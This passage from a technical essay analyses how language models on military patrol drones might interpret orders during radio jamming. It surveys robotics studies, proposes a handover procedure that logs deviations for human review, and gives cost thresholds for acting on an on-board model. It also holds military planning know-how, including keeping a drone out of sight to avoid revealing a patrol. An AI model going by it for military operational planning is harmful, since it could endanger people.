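Nguyen and colleagues only propose this arrangement. They simulated a simpler division of labour in a search for wildfire survivors. The burnt area, taken from the January 2025 Eaton fire near Los Angeles, had about 300 points to visit. GPT-4.1 at the ground station divided the points among the drones, and each drone used TinyLLaMA, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to plan a route through its share. Software counted the points in each answer and, if there were too many or too few, reported the error to the model and prompted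 it again.

With 8 drones, the new system finished the search in under 25 minutes, while a simple rule that assigned each point to the nearest drone that wasn't too busy took over 30. With 12 drones, the times were under 17 and over 22 minutes. An earlier planner based on language models took about as long as the new system but missed more points. A conventional route optimiser would have been a stronger baseline than the simple rule.

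The counting check also misses a route that drops one real point and invents another, because the total is still right. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 invented or omitted points when it had too many drones for a small fire, and that TinyLLaMA planned badly when too few drones had to cover a large one. Their simulation settings don't include loss of the link. The study supports giving the ground station the overall view and each drone its own route, but it doesn't test how either model would interpret an order.

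### Calling the large model only when the small one struggles

The best measurements of a mixed design come from robot arms. *VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A small model runs on the robot until the camera view looks unlike those in past successes and, at the same time, 16 plans sampled from the model disagree with one another. The arm then returns to its starting position, and a large model on a server takes over for the rest of the task.

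| Simulated tasks | Small model alone | Large model alone | Handover | Fewer requests to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 83.8% | 96.8% | 94.4% | 77% |
| Different goals | 76.3% | 94.0% | 91.0% | 60% |
| Different layouts | 67.3% | 94.0% | 89.7% | 49% |
| Long tasks | 35.0% | 93.2% | 63.6% | 34% |

Handover recovered most of the large model's advantage on the three sets of short tasks. Nishio estimates that the saving on the first set would let one server support about 12 robots instead of two. The same calculation applies to a human reviewer overseeing several drones.

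Long tasks went much worse. The large model succeeded on 93.2% of them when it had control from the start, but it finished only 49% of those it took over. By then the small model had often made a mistake that nobody could undo, or had used too much time. A patrol flight is also a long task, and if the drone has already flown low over the wood, a better model can't make the flight secret again.

Needless handovers did little harm. On the first set, the small model would have finished 28 of the tasks it handed over, and the large model finished all 28 too. This supports using a sensitive alarm while the link is up. In an outage, the alarm can't hand the task to the large model, but it can still stop the small model and start the fallback behaviour. Nishio simulated delays of up to about a second but no outages.

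In a related design, from *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the server sends a summary of the task, which the robot combines with its current camera view. This design tolerates late messages, but according to the paper, a long disconnection can make even the summary out of date, so the robot still needs timestamps and a local fallback.

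### Moving roles between computers during the flight

*AERIS* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work more finely, into roles such as describing the camera picture, finding landmarks and choosing the next move. Each role goes to a small model or other program, and a table records which computer runs it. When one computer slows down, the software moves as few roles as possible to another and leaves the rest of the workflow alone.

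The models produce a decision every two seconds, and a controller running 50 times a second carries it out. If a decision is late or badly formed, AERIS reuses the last valid one. That is sensible for a single missed deadline, but if an essential role were on the ground, a 20-minute outage would mean 600 missed deadlines in a row, and the drone would repeat an old decision the whole time.

The test used a simulator in which drones follow directions such as "turn left after the red-roofed building". A flight succeeded if the drone stopped within 20 metres of the goal.

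| Version, in unfamiliar places | Success | Execution errors | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AERIS | 20.5% | 1.9% | 1.42 s |
| Without moving roles | 18.3% | 5.1% | 1.60 s |
| Without tracking the current step of the instruction | 5.0% | 12.5% | 4.55 s |

Moving roles mainly kept decisions on time. Tracking the current step mattered far more, which suggests that a designer should first make sure the model keeps track of its place in the order. The best older method in the comparison managed 4.5%. On a separate validation set, human pilots succeeded 81.7% of the time and AERIS 25.8%. Lou and colleagues attribute much of the gap to recovery, because people who missed a landmark looked around until they found their place again, and AERIS often couldn't.

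In the real flights, AERIS ran on a ground station. In one, the drone streamed video to the station, and in the other, the station directed a formation of very small drones. Jamming would have stopped both. Moving roles would help the patrol drone only if a complete set of them could fit on board when the link failed, which would already require an on-board model.

### Flying back to ask

A drone can also go back to where its radio works. *iHERO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plans such returns for robots exploring a building, without a language model. The operator sets a limit on how old the information they receive may get. The robots meet in pairs at agreed places, swap maps, fix their next meeting and decide whether one of them must report to the operator before then. Each report covers the whole team, and the operator can reply with a region to explore first, a new limit or a plan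 to move.

The limit on how old the operator's news can be restricts how far the robots can go. In a simulated office of 50 by 30 metres, six robots with a limit of 120 seconds explored 53% of the floor, and the last three trips back added only 6%, 2% and 4% to the operator's map. With a limit of 240 seconds, they explored the whole floor. Under a limit of 150 seconds, four robots covered 69.5% of the same office when the operator stayed put and 100% when the operator could follow them in. In a test with four real ground robots and a limit of 120 seconds, the news was never more than 102 seconds old.

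Tian and colleagues derive an upper bound on the distance. For a single vehicle it comes to:

- Greatest distance beyond radio contact = speed × time limit ÷ 2.

If the patrol's commander wanted news every five minutes, a drone flying at 10 metres per second could go at most 1.5 kilometres past the point where its radio stops working.

In *ACHORD*, Saboia, Clark and colleagues (2022) let the robot decide when to return. Once it has more than 300 kilobytes of unsent data, it heads for the nearest place with a strong signal. If the backlog hasn't shrunk after 60 seconds there, it moves closer to the base. It resumes exploring when the backlog drops below 200 kilobytes. The team used this system underground with up to six robots. In one competition run, a robot went 1,058 seconds without getting any data through, nearly as long as the patrol's expected outage.

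The patrol drone should decide whether to return based on how much a person's answer could change what it does next, rather than on the volume of data. A rule based on volume would send it back for one 821-kilobyte photograph of an empty field but not for the sentence "five people under trees".

The trip also has to fit in the time left. Suppose the jamming stops at the river, the drone needs two and a half minutes there to send a cropped picture and get an answer, and the second look takes a minute and a half. The drone must be back across the river within ten minutes of the sighting, and it has to fly between the wood and the river three times. That leaves two minutes per leg, so asking works only if the wood is within 1.2 kilometres of the river. Asking also uses up the time left for searching.

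Robots in a team can relay a link to the one that needs it. *MoRoCo* (Tian, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extends iHERO so that a robot can ask an operator to confirm or change an action, or to give direct help, while other robots form a chain of relays between them. In a simulation with two operators and eight robots, forming a chain took 16 to 44 seconds, and the team completed all five tasks that needed one. Four of these were requests from operators and one was a robot's request for help, but none was a request to confirm an action, which the patrol drone would need most.

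### A handover procedure

Any mixed design has to transfer authority to the drone when the link fails and back to a person when the link returns. The steps below have precedents in separate systems, but the full sequence is an untested proposal.

1. Detect the outage. The drone and the ground station exchange short messages that each side acknowledges, and the drone declares an outage when none has got through for a set time, such as 60 seconds. Measuring signal strength isn't enough, since one direction can fail while the other works. *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* (2025), a survey, warns that robots may keep waiting for a server when the network has failed completely. A timer ends the wait.
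2. Freeze the approved intent. The drone keeps a copy of the order, the tasking and the bounds that its software can't alter. *UAVGENT* (2026) describes something similar, in which a language model stores a summary of the operator's intent and steps in only when the drones' behaviour departs from it. Each reinterpretation should start from the frozen copy and the new facts, never from the last reinterpretation. If each rewrite had a 5% chance of losing a limit, a chain of five would lose it 23% of the time.
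3. Reinterpret only within the approved bounds. The on-board model proposes a change only when no prepared branch covers the event. The plan checker tests the proposal, and the drone uses its fallback behaviour if the proposal fails or the model is too likely to be wrong.
4. Log each change as a difference from the approved tasking, with its time and reason. "21:10, moved search line 6 west by 500 m, person waving" takes about 60 bytes, so it can cross even a very poor link.
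5. On reconnection, report the differences and let a person overrule them. The reviewer can accept the changes, restore the frozen tasking or send a new one. The drone continues its current tasking until it has received and acknowledged the decision.

If the acknowledgement in step 5 gets lost, the staff can't tell which tasking the drone is flying, and should plan for either until they hear from it again. A drone that comes back into contact can also clog the link with its backlog. When Saboia and colleagues required all critical messages to arrive in order, queues built up and the congestion lasted after contact returned. Sorting the data more finely by urgency made the queues much shorter. The patrol drone should therefore send its list of changes first and its pictures later.

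The drone may also need to get out of a bad position before it hands over control. Resetting the arm before handover raised Nishio's success rates by 5 to 15 percentage points. The equivalent for the patrol drone is to fly clear of the wood before contacting the ground station, so that it isn't hovering there while somebody reads its message.

How much the person can overrule is a separate choice. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes teams of planetary exploration robots in which one operator can step in at the level of the whole mission, a single robot or its driving controls. The paper still lists mission-level autonomy during longer blackouts as future work.

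### New orders that arrive late

Suppose the order to search the farm, sent at minute 14, reaches the drone at minute 22 through a brief gap in the jamming, when there may still be time to obey it. The order is newer than the one the drone is following but is based on older facts than the drone now has, so the drone should not automatically obey or ignore it.

*Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) calls a mission outdated when its goals have already been met, have become impossible or no longer matter. The drone can check the first two itself, because its log shows whether it has already searched the farm and its battery reading shows whether it can get there. Only the staff know whether the farm still matters, so the drone has to rely on the order's expiry time for that.

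The drone should also treat new limits and new tasks differently. A new limit, such as "stay away from the wood", should apply as soon as it arrives, provided the drone can still get home. A new task should first pass the same checks as any other plan, and its route has to take account of what the drone has learned since the order was written. For example, if the straight line to the farm crosses the wood where somebody was waving, the drone should go round the wood.

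Orders can also arrive out of sequence. If the staff send "search the farm" and then "forget the farm, come home", a radio that keeps retrying may deliver the second order first. Sequence numbers let the drone discard the older order when it arrives late. Each message should contain the complete tasking, because the drone can't interpret "same as before, but further west" if it never received the previous message. Complete taskings also let the drone act on an urgent order without waiting for an earlier one.

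### Conflicting readings among several vehicles

Two drones that start with the same order can develop different understandings of the mission during an outage. *Position* (2025), on teams of language-model agents, notes that agents may adopt competing interpretations of the same high-level goal. They may also have seen different things. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) treats this divergence mathematically. Each vehicle keeps a map of the target's probable location, the maps diverge during a blackout, and the team has to merge them on reconnection without being misled by false detections.

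That method merges position estimates, but it can't merge two readings of what the commander wants. Say one patrol drone concludes that the five people are the patrol and keeps away, while a second concludes that they are strangers and keeps searching overhead. Averaging those conclusions gives nothing useful. It is safer for all the drones to adopt the more cautious reading until a person can decide, so here both would keep away. The drawback is that one drone's mistake can then close part of the search area to all of them.

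Limits set for one drone may also fail for two. If each drone may spend four minutes within 500 metres of the same people, the pair can spend eight minutes there without either breaking its limit. The staff can split the four minutes between the drones before launch, or give each drone its own area so that only one has to decide about a given wood. Separate areas are the better default under jamming because they need no radio.

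When the drones can communicate, they should exchange observations rather than interpretations. A drone that receives "five people, this position, minute 20" can use its own model to interpret the sighting, whereas "strangers at the wood" may pass on the first drone's mistake as fact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that small errors grow as messages pass along a chain of agents, that a model may invent details missing from an ambiguous message, and that it may mistake a prohibition for an instruction. The patrol order contains a prohibition that a model could misread in this way.

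Sending no report is better than sending a guess. In the indoor simulations of *IndoorR2X* (2026), a language model planned for a team of robots using reports from sensors around the building. Missing detections made the robots travel further but didn't lower their success rate. Wrong reports about an object's state lowered it considerably, because they led to planning errors that the team couldn't recover from. Late reports had an effect between the two, and the success rate fell from 92% to 90% and then 87% as the delay grew.

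### When an on-board interpretation beats the fallback

Step 3 of the handover procedure needs a test for when the on-board model is good enough to use. Suppose a correct action costs nothing, the fallback behaviour costs F and a wrong action costs W. If a share q of the accepted proposals is wrong, acting on one costs q × W on average. That is less than F when:

- q < F ÷ W.

With F = 1 and W = 10, at most 10% of the accepted proposals may be wrong. These illustrative values match the earlier assumption that revealing the patrol is nine times as bad as a clear picture is good, but they are measured from the best outcome instead of the fallback.

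The rule is a case of Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers that may decline to answer. In the version given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a system should answer only when its confidence exceeds one minus the penalty for declining, with the penalty for an error set at 1. Here the penalty for declining is F ÷ W, or 0.1, which gives the same 90% threshold as before. The drone needs to know only whether its confidence should be above or below 90%, but even that is hard to determine. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule assumes exact knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

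A model that is wrong more often than the limit may still be usable if checks remove enough of its errors. Let e be the model's error rate and c the share of errors that the checks catch, and assume that they never reject a correct plan. Then:

- Share of accepted proposals that are wrong = e × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − e × c).

For a model that is wrong 25% of the time, this falls below 10% only if c is more than two thirds. The totals for 100 situations show why:

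| Policy | Correct actions | Wrong actions | Fallbacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fall back | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Act on every proposal | 75 | 25 | 0 | 250 |
| Checks catch two thirds of errors | 75 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 100 |
| Checks catch 80% of errors | 75 | 5 | 20 | 70 |

Using this model without checks would do two and a half times as much damage as leaving it switched off. The more correct proposals the checks reject, the more errors they have to catch to make the model worth using. If they reject 30% of correct proposals, they have to catch about 77% of the errors.

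The best small model that Michelson and colleagues tested got 22.35% of the questions about drone missions wrong. With these costs, checks would have to catch about 61% of its errors. A plan checker may well catch fewer, because the most dangerous misreadings of an order can stay within every stated limit.

A wrong benchmark answer isn't always harmful, however. In the search-and-rescue question described earlier, returning at once counts as wrong, but it is roughly what the fallback would have done. If 10 of a model's 25 errors were needless returns with a penalty of 1 each, and the other 15 had a penalty of 10 each, the average penalty would be 6.4 and the limit would rise from 10% to about 16%. The calculation also assumes that a correct action has no penalty, which is generous because a second look uses battery.

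If 2% of the model's proposals for distant photographs and 30% of its proposals for low passes are wrong, the two together might pass the test even though the low passes alone would fail it badly. Each kind of action therefore needs its own test results as well as its own threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining also changes from case to case. The tests also have to be fairly large. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of accepted proposals are wrong, a team that checks 100 of them can find no more than about four wrong.

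### The rule on the patrol flight

For the patrol drone, the answer depends heavily on the fallback. The penalties below are again illustrative, with a wrong action always set at 10.

| Event | What the drone does without the model | Cost of that | Share of proposals that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people under trees, no branch prepared | Flies on with a blurred picture | 1 | 10% |
| Five people under trees, branch prepared | Takes one picture from 300 metres to the side | 0.3 | 3% |
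| One of them runs out and waves | Keeps searching in plain view | 4 | 40% |

The prepared branch makes the on-board model much harder to justify for the event that seemed to require it. With an error limit of 3%, checks would have to catch more than 90% of the errors of a model that is wrong a quarter of the time. The staff should let the branch handle the five people and prevent the model from overriding it.

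The answer is the opposite for the waving soldier, because continuing the search pattern is itself harmful. A model that gets one proposal in four wrong is then better than the fallback, even without any checks. Nobody has measured how often a small model would misjudge such an event, and the error rate is probably higher than on multiple-choice questions. But the model could be wrong almost 40% of the time and still be worth using. The bounds also limit how bad its mistakes can be.

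### Ground station, vehicle or both

In the table, the ground-only design includes the prepared branches because they need no language model in flight. The on-board-only design uses a single small model throughout. The mixed design relies on the large model and the commander before launch, and lets a small model on the drone act only when no branch fits.

| | Ground only | On board only | Mixed |
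|---|---|---|---|
| Order before launch | Large model, checked by the commander | Small model, checked by the commander | Large model, checked by the commander |
| Five people at minute 20 | Branch takes a picture from the side | Small model decides | Branch takes a picture from the side |
| Soldier waves | Drone stays in plain view | Small model may move the drone away | Small model may move the drone away |
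| Response to a picture while the link works | About 10 s, plus review | Seconds to half a minute | As on board, and a person can correct it |
| Response during the outage | None before minute 30 | Seconds to half a minute | Seconds to half a minute |
| If the enemy captures the drone | Tasking and branches | Full order and model | Order, tasking, branches and model |
| What needs testing | Large model, reviewer and branches | Small model on every kind of event | Both models, the branches and the handover |

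The 10-second delay is the field-radio estimate from *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, and it is probably too high. Even so, the patrol drone would fly only about 100 metres in that time, so the delay is no reason to reject the ground station while the link works.

Given these trade-offs, the mixed design is the best of the three for the patrol flight. On-board-only interpretation gives up the larger model before launch, when there is time to use it, and works no better than the mixed design during the outage. It makes sense mainly for a team without an adequate ground computer, or once a small model interprets orders as well as a large one.

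The choice between the mixed and ground-only designs is closer, and it depends on how much harm the fallback does in events that nobody foresaw. If the model is wrong 25% of the time and the checks catch none of its errors, it is worth using only when that harm is rated above 2.5. The staff rated it 4 for the waving soldier. If they decided that a drone passing in plain view does little harm, perhaps because the enemy is far away, the rating could drop to 1 or 2. The ground-only design would then be better, and it would also be cheaper and easier to test.

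The choice could also reverse if such events are rare. If the fallback has a loss of 4 and the model an average loss of 2.5, the model saves 1.5 per event. If an event occurs on one flight in 20, the saving averages 0.075 per flight. The computer, however, shortens every flight. Even in its 7-watt mode, the smallest Jetson in the earlier comparison takes more than a minute off a 40-minute flight, before counting its weight. For a unit that flies the same quiet route every day, that minute of searching may be worth more than a model it almost never needs.

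The case for the ground station would also be stronger if the wood were within 1.2 kilometres of the river or a second drone could relay messages, because a person could then look at the picture and answer in time. The on-board model would be a reserve for flights on which nobody answered.
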